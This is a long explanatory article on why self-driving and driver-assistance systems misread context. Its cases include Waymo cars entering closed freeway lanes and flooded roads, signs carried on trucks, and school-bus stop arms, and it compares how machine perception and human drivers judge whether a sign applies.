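Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events, and again after those in the Bay Area. It then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and give remote workers more ways to help. Waymo began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway trips from 25 June, and had the new software on all its cars by 29 June.

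### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

Within a few months, Waymos were entering closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026. According to Tiền Phong, the cars had not correctly identified lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could drive on freeways. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases.

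According to the press reports, the fault again lies in recognising the closure, which involves both seeing and interpreting. The software has to infer that a lane is closed, because a camera cannot detect a closure as an object. Even after detecting every cone in a row, it must work out that the cones close the lane to the left and not the one to the right. A patrol car parked across a lane also closes it, but the same car on the shoulder does not.

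In the same period, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, also known as a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more highway patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding back traffic while crews clear debris or a crash further ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it in California, but he used common sense, slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder as it tried to get past, until the police blocked its way.

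The car almost certainly detected the patrol car, since it steered around it. But it seems not to have recognized that a police car weaving across several lanes is a command to everyone behind. Alternatively, its planner may have treated the swerving vehicle as a hazard and prioritized getting past it, much as Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area entries would suggest. The public accounts do not establish which of these happened.

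California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Its spokesman, quoted by Rivers, called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment present. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of the entries were in Burlingame. Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide the following week and filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November.

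The halt was also the interim remedy. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent one. The next recorded entry came about three months after the June update, although the update had improved both recognition and priorities. The update either worked only for some kinds of closure or did not work well enough.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in.

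Waymo described the defect in general terms as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on "higher speed roadways". This could be an error of interpretation, if the software underestimated the depth. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water much better than the road beneath it, and a deep flood can look much like a shallow puddle. It could also be an error of priority, if the software classified the water as dangerous but rated stopping in the lane as worse.

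The mention of higher speeds makes the second explanation a little more likely, because the speed limit affects the danger of stopping but not the depth of the water. The trade-off is the same as with the man in the stop-sign T-shirt. On a quiet street, driving into deep water might be 20 times as harmful as a needless stop, so the car should stop once the probability of deep water is above about 5%. With fast traffic close behind, driving into deep water might be only five times as harmful as a needless stop, and the threshold rises to about 17%. A car that estimates a 10% chance of deep water would stop on the street and continue on the fast road. These figures are illustrative, and deep water is also more dangerous at speed, which lowers the threshold on the fast road.

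Slowing down instead of stopping works for a puddle, but a car that does this at a flooded road still ends up in the water.

Waymo responded the same day with weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads at risky times. These reduce the number of floods the cars encounter but don't change how the cars respond to one. The 6 May filing described these measures as an interim remedy, with a final one still in development, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

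### Fire hoses

A car can drive over most flat things on the ground without harm, but a fire hose in use across a road may be supplying water to firefighters inside a building. California law forbids driving over one unless something like a hose ramp protects it.

In January 2023, San Francisco's transport agencies told state regulators about two incidents involving Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. In 2022, a Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using. Another drove into the area of an active fire that January and approached the hoses on the ground. Firefighters tried to keep it off the hoses, but it stopped only after they smashed one of its front windows.

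These accounts come from people outside the car, so they do not show what caused the errors. The software may have failed to detect a hose lying flat on a wet street, or may have classified it as debris that was safe to drive over. In the second incident, the car also failed to respond to firefighters, whose gestures should have been enough to stop it even if it had not detected the hoses. No recall report explains either case.

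### Two earlier crashes

The first pedestrian death involving an automated test vehicle combined several of these faults. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, it was then some 110 metres away, and firm braking would have stopped it in about 28. But the software classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and whenever the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When it finally detected that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed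 it to do to guard against false alarms. The NTSB, however, named as the probable cause the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within a few minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it extended across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck did not stop after the first collision. No one was injured. Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks were persistently facing different directions. The cars had detected the pickup, but presumably the software predicted that it would move like a vehicle under its own power, when it could only follow the tow truck. Waymo updated its cars by mid-January and in February 2024 recalled the earlier software, which had been running on 444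 vehicles.

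## Why can a correct detection lead to the wrong action?

The Waymo in Atlanta had detected the school bus before driving around it, and the Tesla that stopped for Weedman's billboard had correctly detected a stop sign. Both cars misinterpreted what the object meant for their own driving.

A driving system can correctly identify a sign or signal and still act wrongly, because whether the vehicle should obey it depends mostly on things outside the object, such as what holds it up, whether it is in service and which traffic it faces. The system can lose this information, or never receive it, at several stages from training to braking.

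### Labels that name the object but not its role

A detector learns from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers differ from those labels. Suppose one picture shows a traffic light above a junction, another shows a traffic light on a truck, and both are labelled "traffic light". The network gets the lowest loss by giving the same answer for both, so training corrects it if it gives the light on the truck any other class.

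The usual published example is BDD100K, a dataset of American driving videos that, as Elhafsi and colleagues point out, does not separate working traffic lights from those a car should disregard. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each. In one frame from each clip, annotators drew boxes around objects of ten classes and noted whether each object was occluded (partly hidden) or truncated (cut off by the edge of the image). Both notes describe how much of the object is visible.

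However, labels can record function, as BDD100K's do for the road surface. Annotators marked the area where the driver has priority as "directly drivable", and lanes the driver could move into as "alternatively drivable". Yu and colleagues note that the two look identical and that software needs the scene's context to tell them apart. The annotators used the surroundings to distinguish them, and could presumably have labeled the function of traffic lights in the same way.

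Other datasets include some of this information. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), annotators marked an object as a "dummy" if it looked like a sign but wasn't one, such as a sticker on a car or a reflection. *CAR* (2021), which adds attributes to a dataset of street scenes, has a status called "Black" for a traffic light that is disabled or not working.

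Neither label would settle the case of the truck. Its lights were real traffic lights, so "dummy" does not clearly fit. "Black" fits, but it also fits a junction light that has lost power, and many American states require drivers to treat such a light as a stop sign. Labeling only the object cannot be enough, because a stop sign at the end of a side road applies to cars on that road but not to cars on the main road. The annotator would also have to record whether the sign applied to the car with the camera.

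Commercial developers train on their own data and may label much more than the public datasets do. The public datasets show only that a detector can do well by the usual research standards without learning anything about whether a sign applies.

### What a confidence score leaves out

Suppose a detector's scores are perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 97% of the objects it scores at 0.97 as stop signs really are stop signs. The chance that the car has to obey one of them still depends on a second factor:

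P(applies) = P(stop sign) × P(applies, given that it is a stop sign)

The probability that the car should stop is the probability that the detected object is a stop sign, multiplied by the probability that such a sign applies to the car. For a sign on a post at the car's own junction, this might be 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96. For a sign on the back of a truck, it might be 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01. The second factor is invented in both cases. The detector supplies only the first factor. A planner that stops for every detection above some score in effect sets the second factor to 1.

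Elhafsi and colleagues argue that even a model with perfect uncertainty estimates could detect a stop sign on a billboard without flagging the picture as unusual, because a clear picture of a stop sign resembles the training data. In their simulation, a monitor based on the detector's uncertainty flagged only 13% of the stop-sign billboards.

Raising the confidence score required to accept a detection could make the problem worse. A sign on the back of a truck 50 metres ahead faces the camera squarely and stays in view for minutes, while a roadside sign may be behind leaves and in view for only a few seconds. A stricter threshold would therefore tend to discard the real roadside sign before the one on the truck.

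### Signs treated as fixed to the ground

Nearly all signs and traffic lights stay in one place, so software can combine position estimates from many frames into a more accurate one, and it can assume that a sign is still there when a lorry hides it.

Tesla described parts of such a system at its AI Day in 2021. According to *post Tesla AI day 2021*, an unofficial transcript, Karpathy said the network computes three-dimensional positions for traffic signs, traffic lights and cars. *Tesla AI Day* (2021), a set of personal notes on the event, describes a memory that stores new information each time the car travels a certain distance, such as a metre. A memory that stored only the last few seconds might lose signs and lane markings during a long wait at a red light.

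The truck with the traffic lights and the Tesla behind it are both travelling at 80 mph, or about 36 metres per second. Suppose the software stores each light as a fixed point on the road, and matches a new detection to a stored light only if the two are within 5 metres of each other (an invented figure). After about 0.14 seconds the real light has moved 5 metres, so the next detection no longer matches and the software stores another light. This happens about seven times a second for each light on the truck. The stored lights stay where they are, so on a screen that shows the road from the car's point of view, each one approaches at 80 mph and passes overhead.

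That closely matches the display Jalopnik described, but the explanation is an inference, because Jalopnik's report includes none from Tesla. A Tesla patent filing dating back to August 2021, *Vision-based machine learning model for autonomous driving with adjustable virtual camera*, gives it slight support. The filing describes one network for objects "not expected to be fixed", such as vehicles and pedestrians, and another for static features, such as lane markings and crosswalks. But its examples of static features do not include signs or traffic lights. The distance estimate may instead have jumped from frame to frame, though this would more likely have scattered the lights than produced a steady stream.

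The fixed-sign explanation accounts for the display but not for why the car kept going. The unlit lamps may not be the reason, because Tesla's traffic-light feature slows the car for unlit lights as well as green ones, according to the manual. If the feature was on, the car may have kept going because the truck in front did. Under the rules in the manual, when the vehicle in front continues through an intersection with a green or unlit light, the car also continues without asking the driver to confirm. The manual page is undated and covers a different model, so it may not describe the software in that car.

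Tests on other cars show that some commercial systems do tie signs to places. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study from the University of California, Irvine, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds, but three of the four models kept the sign in memory in every trial. Their displays showed a new speed limit as the car passed the empty spot, or kept a stop-sign symbol on until the car had passed it. The fourth never kept the sign, even for 20 seconds.

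This kind of memory prevents misses, but it also preserves false alarms, because one detection is enough. If each of *n* looks at an object has an independent chance *q* of producing a stop-sign detection, the chance that the memory ends up holding a stop sign is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Over 20 looks, a real sign half hidden by leaves, with *q* = 0.3, ends up in memory 99.9% of the time. An advertisement that the detector mistakes for a stop sign in only one look out of 20 ends up there 64% of the time. These figures are invented, and successive frames are far from independent, which lowers both results. But the example is consistent with Wang's comment, in a statement from UC Irvine (2025), that the design makes it "much easier than we expected" to create a fake stop sign.

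Wang and colleagues did not test a moving sign, and they measured what the cars displayed, not whether the cars braked. They also did not name the four models. Their list of five candidates includes the Tesla Model 3, which may or may not have been one of the cars with this memory.

### The error lies between the objects

In the truck example, the system correctly detects both the traffic light and the truck. To act correctly, it also needs to know how the two are related, which is that the truck is carrying the light.

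Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, put this into a formula as part of SAVANT, their method for finding semantic anomalies in driving images:

A(image) = 1 if R(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) ∉ C for some pair of objects *o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ in the scene

A(image) = 0 otherwise

Here R is the relation between two objects, and C is the set of relations expected on a road. The scene is a semantic anomaly (A = 1) if at least one pair of objects has a relation outside C.

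The paper's example is a truck carrying traffic lights. The relation between the truck and the road is "driving on", which is in C. The relation R(traffic light, truck) is "carried on", which is not in C, so A = 1. If we replace the truck with a pole, the relation becomes "mounted on", which is in C, so A = 0. The detector's output for the light can be identical in both scenes.

The formula covers both hazards that a car might wrongly ignore and signals that it should ignore. Another of the paper's examples is a group of police cars crossing the road diagonally, much like the rolling roadblock that a Waymo tried to pass. Police cars and traffic lanes are both familiar, and only the relation between them is unusual.

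But A measures how odd a scene is, not whether a sign applies. A stop sign at the end of a side road has a normal relation to its surroundings, so A = 0, yet it does not apply to a car on the main road. An extended stop arm does apply, and it also counts as normal as long as someone has included "attached to a school bus" in C.

Relating objects in pairs may also not be enough. In many American states, an oncoming driver must stop for a school bus on an undivided road but not on the far side of a median. Whether to stop therefore depends on the stop arm, the bus, the road and the driver's own lane.

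Most of the difficulty is in C. Nobody has written out a complete list of the relations that belong on a road. Brusnicki and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to describe the scene and then judge whether anything in it is out of place.

### Working out whether to stop

Once a system has an estimate of *p*, the probability that the sign applies, it can use the rule from the case of the stop-sign T-shirt. If C_false is the cost of a needless stop and C_miss the cost of running a real sign, that rule rearranges to give a threshold for stopping:

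*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless stop has a cost of 1 and running a real sign has a cost of 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The table applies this threshold to three scenes. Each average cost is the chance of the mistake multiplied by its cost. All the numbers are invented.

| Scene | *p* | Average cost of stopping | Average cost of driving on | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
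| Stop sign on a post at the car's junction | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | Stop |
| Stop signs as cargo on a truck | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | Drive on |
| Extended stop arm on a school bus | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | Stop |

The detector's score is about 0.97 in all three scenes, so a system that uses it in place of *p* stops in all three. Changing how the system weighs the two errors cannot fix this. To make the car drive past the cargo, a developer would have to raise the threshold above 0.97, treating a needless stop as more than 32 times as bad as running a real sign. The car would then also drive past the junction sign and the stop arm, because their scores are the same.

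A good estimate of *p* makes the decision much less sensitive to the costs, but the costs still matter. With the 100-to-1 ratio from the T-shirt example, the threshold falls to 1/101, just under 0.01, and the car would stop for the cargo after all. A developer who wants a very cautious car needs software that can estimate *p* for cargo at well below 0.01.

On American roads, a car that ignored all signs on vehicles would surely do worse overall than one that obeyed every sign. This rule sets *p* to zero for the cargo and the stop arm alike. It does better by 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 each time the car meets a truck carrying stop signs, but worse by 9.9 − 0.01 = 9.89 each time the car meets an extended stop arm. The rule would do better overall only if the car met such trucks more than 11 times as often as it met school buses loading children, and it surely meets the buses more often. The table also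 understates the harm of missing a stop arm, which could kill a child.

A narrower rule would ignore signs only on vehicles that are moving. This works better, because the car would ignore the stop signs on the motorway truck and still obey a bus's stop arm, which the driver extends only when the bus has stopped. But the car would also ignore the large illuminated arrows that road crews mount on slow-moving trucks to direct traffic out of a lane, and those do apply. It would also obey the stop signs on the truck whenever the truck stood still in a queue.

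Position doesn't reliably distinguish stop signs a car should obey from those it should ignore either. According to Tesla's manual, the car does not slow for a traffic light that is at an angle to the camera or in an adjacent lane. That rule is reasonable at most junctions, but a car that applied it to stop signs would respond to a sign carried as cargo on a truck directly ahead and could ignore the stop arm of an oncoming school bus, which is off to the left.

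To get both cases right, software has to combine several facts, including what kind of vehicle has the sign, whether it has stopped, whether its red lights are flashing and whether the arm is out. Adejumo and colleagues constructed 112 scenarios that require this kind of judgement, including traffic signals carried as cargo and an active school-bus stop signal. They specify a correct and an incorrect action for each scenario, so a car that always stops would fail some of them, as would one that never stops.

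### Is this just a gap in the training data?

A simpler explanation is that the software's training examples included no such truck. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* explains the error this way, saying that such software will keep making mistakes as long as its training examples leave out things found on real roads. On this account, context poses no special problem, and the remedy is to collect more examples.

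According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Tesla engineers trained a model to find half-hidden stop signs, sent it to customers' cars and received tens of thousands of new images, which they used to make detection more accurate. The Burger King error also went away after an update.

In both of those cases, though, the detector misidentified what was in the image, so it needed training on the correct label. Suppose Tesla had instead collected 10,000 pictures of trucks carrying traffic lights and labelled every light "traffic light". The detector would have become better at finding traffic lights on trucks. If the software that used its detections treated each one as a signal over the road, the errors could have become more frequent.

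The same is true of the simulated car that Elhafsi and colleagues built with their own stopping rule. More training pictures of billboards, labeled "stop sign", would not have prevented any of its needless stops, because no later part of the system used the difference between a sign and a picture of one.

The explanation is much stronger if "gap in the data" includes gaps in the labels. A network could learn a great deal from 10,000 pictures of trucks if annotators also marked whether each light was in service for the car with the camera. Brusnicki and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They trained a fairly small vision-language model on thousands of driving images, with each whole scene labeled anomalous or normal, and it outperformed every other model they tested. But the training supplied new images and new labels together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

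A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same network on the same pictures, one with plain object labels and one with labels for whether each sign applies, and then show both copies signs on kinds of vehicle absent from training. If the second copy did well, the problem would lie mostly in the labels. If it handled only the kinds of truck it had already seen, that would support Jalopnik's doubts about a fix for one truck.

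For a driving system trained end to end on recordings of human drivers, a gap in the training data may be the right explanation. A person behind a truck full of traffic lights drives on, so the recording already contains the correct action and nobody has to label the lights. It is a practical question whether developers can collect enough of these recordings, which also have to be varied. If the lights on every recorded truck were off, the network could learn that unlit lights never matter, and then drive straight through a junction during a power cut.

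## How do people tell whether a sign applies?

The drivers in such recordings decide which signs to obey, usually without noticing. They can go by what holds a sign up, how high it is, which way it faces, whether it moves, what kind of road they are on, what other drivers do, and who put the sign there and why. The table compares these cues for four kinds of stop sign. A driver should obey every kind except the signs on the truck.

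| Cue | Sign on a post | Signs carried on a truck | School-bus stop arm | Road worker's sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting | Post in the ground | Truck | Bus | Hand or pole |
| Height | About 2 metres | Any | Side of the bus | About head height |
| Facing | One approach to a junction | Any direction | Traffic ahead of and behind the bus | The traffic that has to wait |
| Motion | None | Moves with the traffic | None while children board | Moves with the worker |
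| Kind of road | Usually at a junction | Any, including a motorway | Streets where children live | Road works |
| Other drivers | Stop | Drive on | Mostly stop | Stop |
| Who put it there, and why | Road authority, to control a junction | Haulier, to deliver it | Bus driver, to protect children | Road crew, to protect workers and traffic |

Most of these cues are unreliable on their own, as the stop arm and the worker's sign show. Other drivers' behavior is a better guide, but a driver who copied the five passenger vehicles that passed the stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin would have broken the law. The sign's purpose is the most reliable cue, but drivers have to infer it from the other cues.

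Several weak cues can still add up to a firm answer. Each one multiplies the odds that the sign applies:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the cue if the sign applies ÷ chance of the cue if it does not)

Suppose a driver starts with odds of 20 to 1 that a stop sign facing the car applies. Seeing that the sign is on a truck divides the odds by 20, which makes them even. Being on a motorway divides them by 100, and seeing the sign move with the traffic divides them by another 10, which leaves 1 to 1,000, or a probability of 0.1%. At that probability, even a very cautious driver who considers a missed sign 100 times as bad as a needless stop would drive on. The numbers are invented, and the cues are less independent than the calculation assumes.

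The odds that the stop arm applies also fall to even at first, because the sign is on a vehicle. Then the driver notices a stationary yellow bus, flashing red lights and children on the kerb, and the odds rise to perhaps 1,000 to 1.

### Purpose and authority in American law

American road agencies follow the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD* (2023), the eleventh edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. It took effect on 18 January 2024, according to Iowa DOT's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*. It defines traffic control devices by purpose, as signs, signals, markings and other devices whose "primary purpose" is "communicating a regulatory, warning, or guidance message to road users".

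By this definition, the stop sign on Weedman's billboard was not a traffic control device, since the billboard was presumably there to advertise something. The stop sign on Carr's T-shirt was not one either. The signs on the truck are harder to classify. Their manufacturer made them to instruct traffic, and a literal reader could argue that this is still their primary purpose, although nobody is using them for it yet.

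The previous edition of the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2009) left less room for that argument. Its definition covered only devices placed on, over or beside a road "by authority of a public agency or official having jurisdiction", or by a private road's owner. No such authority placed the cargo there. The 2023 edition dropped authority from the definition, but a separate rule still requires it for any sign within the highway right-of-way. A stop sign that residents put up on their street without permission would therefore seem to meet the new definition but break the placement rule.

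The Federal Highway Administration leaves it to state law, rather than the manual, to require drivers to stop. It recommends that state statutes specify what drivers must do at each regulatory device.

People can also be authorised to place signs or direct traffic. Contractors may install temporary signs at road works once the responsible agency agrees, and the manual recognises that flaggers (workers who direct traffic), uniformed police officers and "other authorized personnel" may control traffic there. A driver who meets a man holding a stop sign cannot check his authorisation, but can look for a high-visibility vest, cones and a work truck, none of which Carr had.

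Whether other drivers must stop for a school bus depends on what the bus driver does as well as on the bus's equipment. A folded stop arm on a moving bus still has the word "stop" on it, but no one has to stop for it.

Road engineers can also make it easier to tell who should obey a signal. Some traffic lights have hoods or louvres so that only drivers in certain lanes can see them. The Federal Highway Administration encourages states to restrict advertisements that resemble traffic control devices, which might have prevented the stops that Weedman's car made. The 2023 manual includes driving automation systems among the operators a device can be meant for, but the definition still depends on the device's purpose, which a camera can't detect.

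### Recognising things in the wrong place

Psychologists have tested how quickly people notice that an object does not fit its surroundings. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, listed five relations that objects normally obey, and illustrated each with a fire hydrant that breaks it:

- Support: the hydrant floats in the air.
- Interposition: the building behind the hydrant shows through it.
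- Probability: the hydrant is in a kitchen.
- Position: the hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- Size: the hydrant is larger than a building.

Traffic lights on a truck break the position relation, because traffic lights are common in street scenes but not on trucks. A stop sign beside a motorway would be more like a hydrant in a kitchen, because the object is unlikely to appear anywhere in that kind of scene.

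In the first experiment, 96 college students read the name of an object and then saw a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to a second point. A dot then marked one position, and the students said whether the named object had been there. They missed 24.9% of the objects in normal places and 45.0% of those that broke one or more relations. An odd object did not make the normal objects around it harder to recognise, so the students had apparently understood the scene even when one object did not belong in it.

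In the second experiment, another 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear. They had to decide whether it broke any of the relations. After the same brief glimpse, they caught 88% of the violations and wrongly reported one for 10.3% of the normal objects.

A person could tell from a list of the objects in a scene that a hydrant does not belong in a kitchen. They must also notice how the two objects are related to see that a hydrant does not belong on a mailbox. Participants detected both kinds of misplacement about equally well, taking in the relation along with the objects in a single glance. Brusnicki and colleagues' formula requires the same information about how objects are related to tell a traffic light on a truck from one on a pole.

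Later research supports this. In *Spatial context in recognition*, Bar and Ullman (1996) found that people recognise objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects are positioned correctly relative to each other. In *The Perception of Relations*, Hafri and Firestone argue that the visual system categorises relations, such as an apple being in a bowl or a bowl being on a table, automatically, much as it registers colour and shape. If they are right, a driver may see at once that a truck is carrying traffic lights, without first seeing the lights and then reasoning about them.

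Melissa Võ calls the rules for how objects usually go together a "scene grammar". In her account, summarised in a symposium abstract from the Vision Sciences Society (2022), certain "anchor objects" guide people's search for other things, as when a sink helps them find soap. A junction might help them find a traffic light in the same way.

Context can even determine what people think an object is. *The role of context in object recognition*, a 2007 review by Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba, includes a blurred street scene in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian. The "pedestrian" is the same blurred shape as the car, turned 90 degrees.

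### Comparing people with models

In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed people and computer models the same out-of-context images. They generated 15,773 test images of household scenes with objects from 36 classes. A mug, for example, might float 25 centimetres above its usual place, appear somewhere unlikely or be four times its normal size. They recruited 400 online participants per experiment, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and typed one word to name the object in a marked box.

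People and CRTNet, the team's own model, were both less accurate when an object appeared in odd surroundings. People also did worse when the object was enlarged, although larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

The team also used photographs with objects pasted into them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. DenseNet, a network, received only the object, cropped from the picture.

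| Object size and viewer | Normal scene | Unsuitable scene | Almost no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, people | 56.0 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Small, CRTNet | 50.2 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| Small, DenseNet | 13.1 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Large, people | 88.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| Large, CRTNet | 92.9 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| Large, DenseNet | 74.9 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

The small objects span between half a degree and one degree of the viewer's visual field. A stop sign 0.75 metres wide spans the same angle at a distance of:

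0.75 ÷ tan(1°) ≈ 43 m to 0.75 ÷ tan(0.5°) ≈ 86 m

A driver in town or on a country road has to start braking at roughly that distance. The large objects correspond to a stop sign 5 or 6 metres away, when it is too late to stop. Context therefore helps people most at the distances where they have to decide. The effect is probably smaller for stop signs, because a red octagon is easier to recognise than most household objects.

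CRTNet is also a good example of why recognition and applicability need different treatment. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings, then combines them:

final answer = *c* × (object alone) + (1 − *c*) × (object with surroundings)

Here *c* is the model's confidence in its prediction from the object alone. For a clear view of a stop sign on a truck, *c* might be 0.97, so the prediction that uses the truck and the motorway would have a weight of only 3%. That is sensible for naming the object, because the surroundings don't change what it is. But a driver needs the surroundings to decide whether to stop, however clear the view, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still brake for the sign on the truck.

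None of the experiments on people asked participants whether an object required them to do anything. Participants looked at still pictures for a fifth of a second or less, while a driver behind a truck can watch it for minutes and see that the signs on it keep pace with the car. The experiments are good evidence that people take in the relations between objects very quickly. Drivers plausibly use this ability to decide which signs to obey, but the experiments did not test that.

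Bomatter and colleagues consider a completely fair comparison between people and machines close to impossible, because people have decades of visual experience. Their models are also from 2021 and could only choose from a fixed list of classes. Newer vision-language models can describe a truck as carrying traffic lights, so these scores are weak evidence of the gap between people and machines today.

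### An officer behind a passing truck

Some commands still apply when the driver can no longer see them. Suppose a police officer at a junction raises a hand to stop a driver, and a truck then crosses between them. The driver remembers the officer and waits, which the Waymo in the hand-signal crash failed to do.

People are used to reasoning about things they cannot see. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) tested this with a "lift-the-flap" task, in which participants learned new rules about which objects go with which surroundings and then had to infer the identity of a hidden object from what was around it. The driver's task is easier in one way, because the driver has already seen the officer, but the driver also has to judge whether the officer's command still applies.

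A rough calculation suggests that it does. Suppose officers direct traffic at a junction for 20 minutes on average, and the truck blocks the view for 2.4 seconds. The chance that the officer has left in that time is about:

2.4 ÷ 1,200 = 0.2%

The officer is more likely to have changed the command. If the officer changes it about every 30 seconds, the chance of a change during the same gap is 2.4 ÷ 30, or 8%. Both figures are illustrative, but they support waiting for another look.

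The driver can judge this better by considering why the officer raised a hand. If it was to let cross traffic through, the truck blocking the driver's view is part of that traffic, so its passing is evidence that the command still holds. If the truck clears and the officer is walking back to a patrol car, the officer has evidently finished, even without waving the driver on.

### How people get it wrong

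People's expectations help them recognise a sign in its usual place but can make them miss one elsewhere. A Federal Highway Administration report on driver expectancy links violated expectations to longer reaction times, confusion and error.

Experience can make drivers worse at identifying signs in unexpected places. Borowsky, Shinar and Parmet, in *Sign location, sign recognition, and driver expectancies*, briefly showed 20 experienced drivers pictures of real roads, some with a no-right-turn sign on the right-hand kerb, where drivers expect it, and others with the same sign on the left. Experienced drivers identify signs better than beginners do when the signs are in the expected place, but worse when they are not.

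Drivers can also miss a sign in plain view because they are not looking for one. *What controls attention in natural environments?* (2001) describes a driving simulation in which stop signs were visible for limited periods. Whether drivers detected a sign depended heavily on their instructions and on the sign's surroundings. The researchers concluded that drivers have to search actively for signs, and that how often they search depends on where they have learned to expect them.

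On the road, these misses probably matter more than slow recognition. In Biederman's first experiment, people took 31 milliseconds longer to recognise objects that broke a relation. At 100 km/h, a car travels less than a metre in that time:

27.8 × 0.031 ≈ 0.9 m

The true delay is probably somewhat longer, because Biederman and colleagues had to exclude 36 of the violation scenes from this comparison, and those tended to be difficult. But a driver who misses a sign may not brake at all.

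The largest count of human errors in a comparable situation comes from a survey of school bus drivers by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services (NASDPTS). The drivers record each vehicle that illegally passes their stopped bus. School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) reports that 101,334 bus drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia counted 56,024 such vehicles on one day in the 2025–26 school year.

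These drivers were about 26.2% of the national total. If the rest had similar experiences, about 213,800 vehicles passed buses illegally that day, which would be more than 38.4 million over a 180-day school year. The average of 0.55 illegal passes per bus per day is the lowest since the survey began in 2011. But 3.45% of the vehicles passed on the right, where children get on and off, the highest share so far.

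The survey does not establish why people passed. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, discusses bus passings in terms of "look but fail to see" errors, in which people look straight at something without registering it. Other drivers may see the stop arm but make a human context error, wrongly believing that it does not apply to them, for instance because they misunderstand the rule about medians. Some presumably understand the signal and do not want to wait.

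The count is also uncertain. MnDOT, Minnesota's transport department, found indications that stop-arm violations in the state are significantly underreported. In School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, Still Too Many*, Hout warns of a margin of error because bus drivers do the counting.

He also wants the survey to include vehicles that stop legally. If a bus makes 40 stops a day (an invented figure), 0.55 passings a day is about one for every 73 stops. But the number of other vehicles varies from stop to stop, so this is not the chance that a driver who meets a stopped bus will pass it. Checking Peña's claim that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers around school buses would require knowing that chance for both.

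## How often do these errors happen, and how much harm do they do?

No regulator counts context errors separately. The closest official counts are of needless braking, which many drivers call phantom braking. These counts mix context errors, such as stopping for a sign on a billboard, with other kinds of errors, such as braking for a shadow.

The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in February 2022, after complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and closed it on 29 June 2026 without a recall. In its closing summary, the agency counted 25,900 reported incidents among 695,000 cars, nearly all of them in Tesla's own records, and no crashes or injuries (NHTSA, 2026). Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override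 the slowdown.

That makes about 3.7 reports for every 100 cars, but this is not the rate of needless braking. Many owners never report an incident, and NHTSA does not verify complaints, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) pointed out. Complaints also rose with publicity, including news of the investigation. They later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, so the fall is consistent with a successful repair, although some owners may have stopped reporting.

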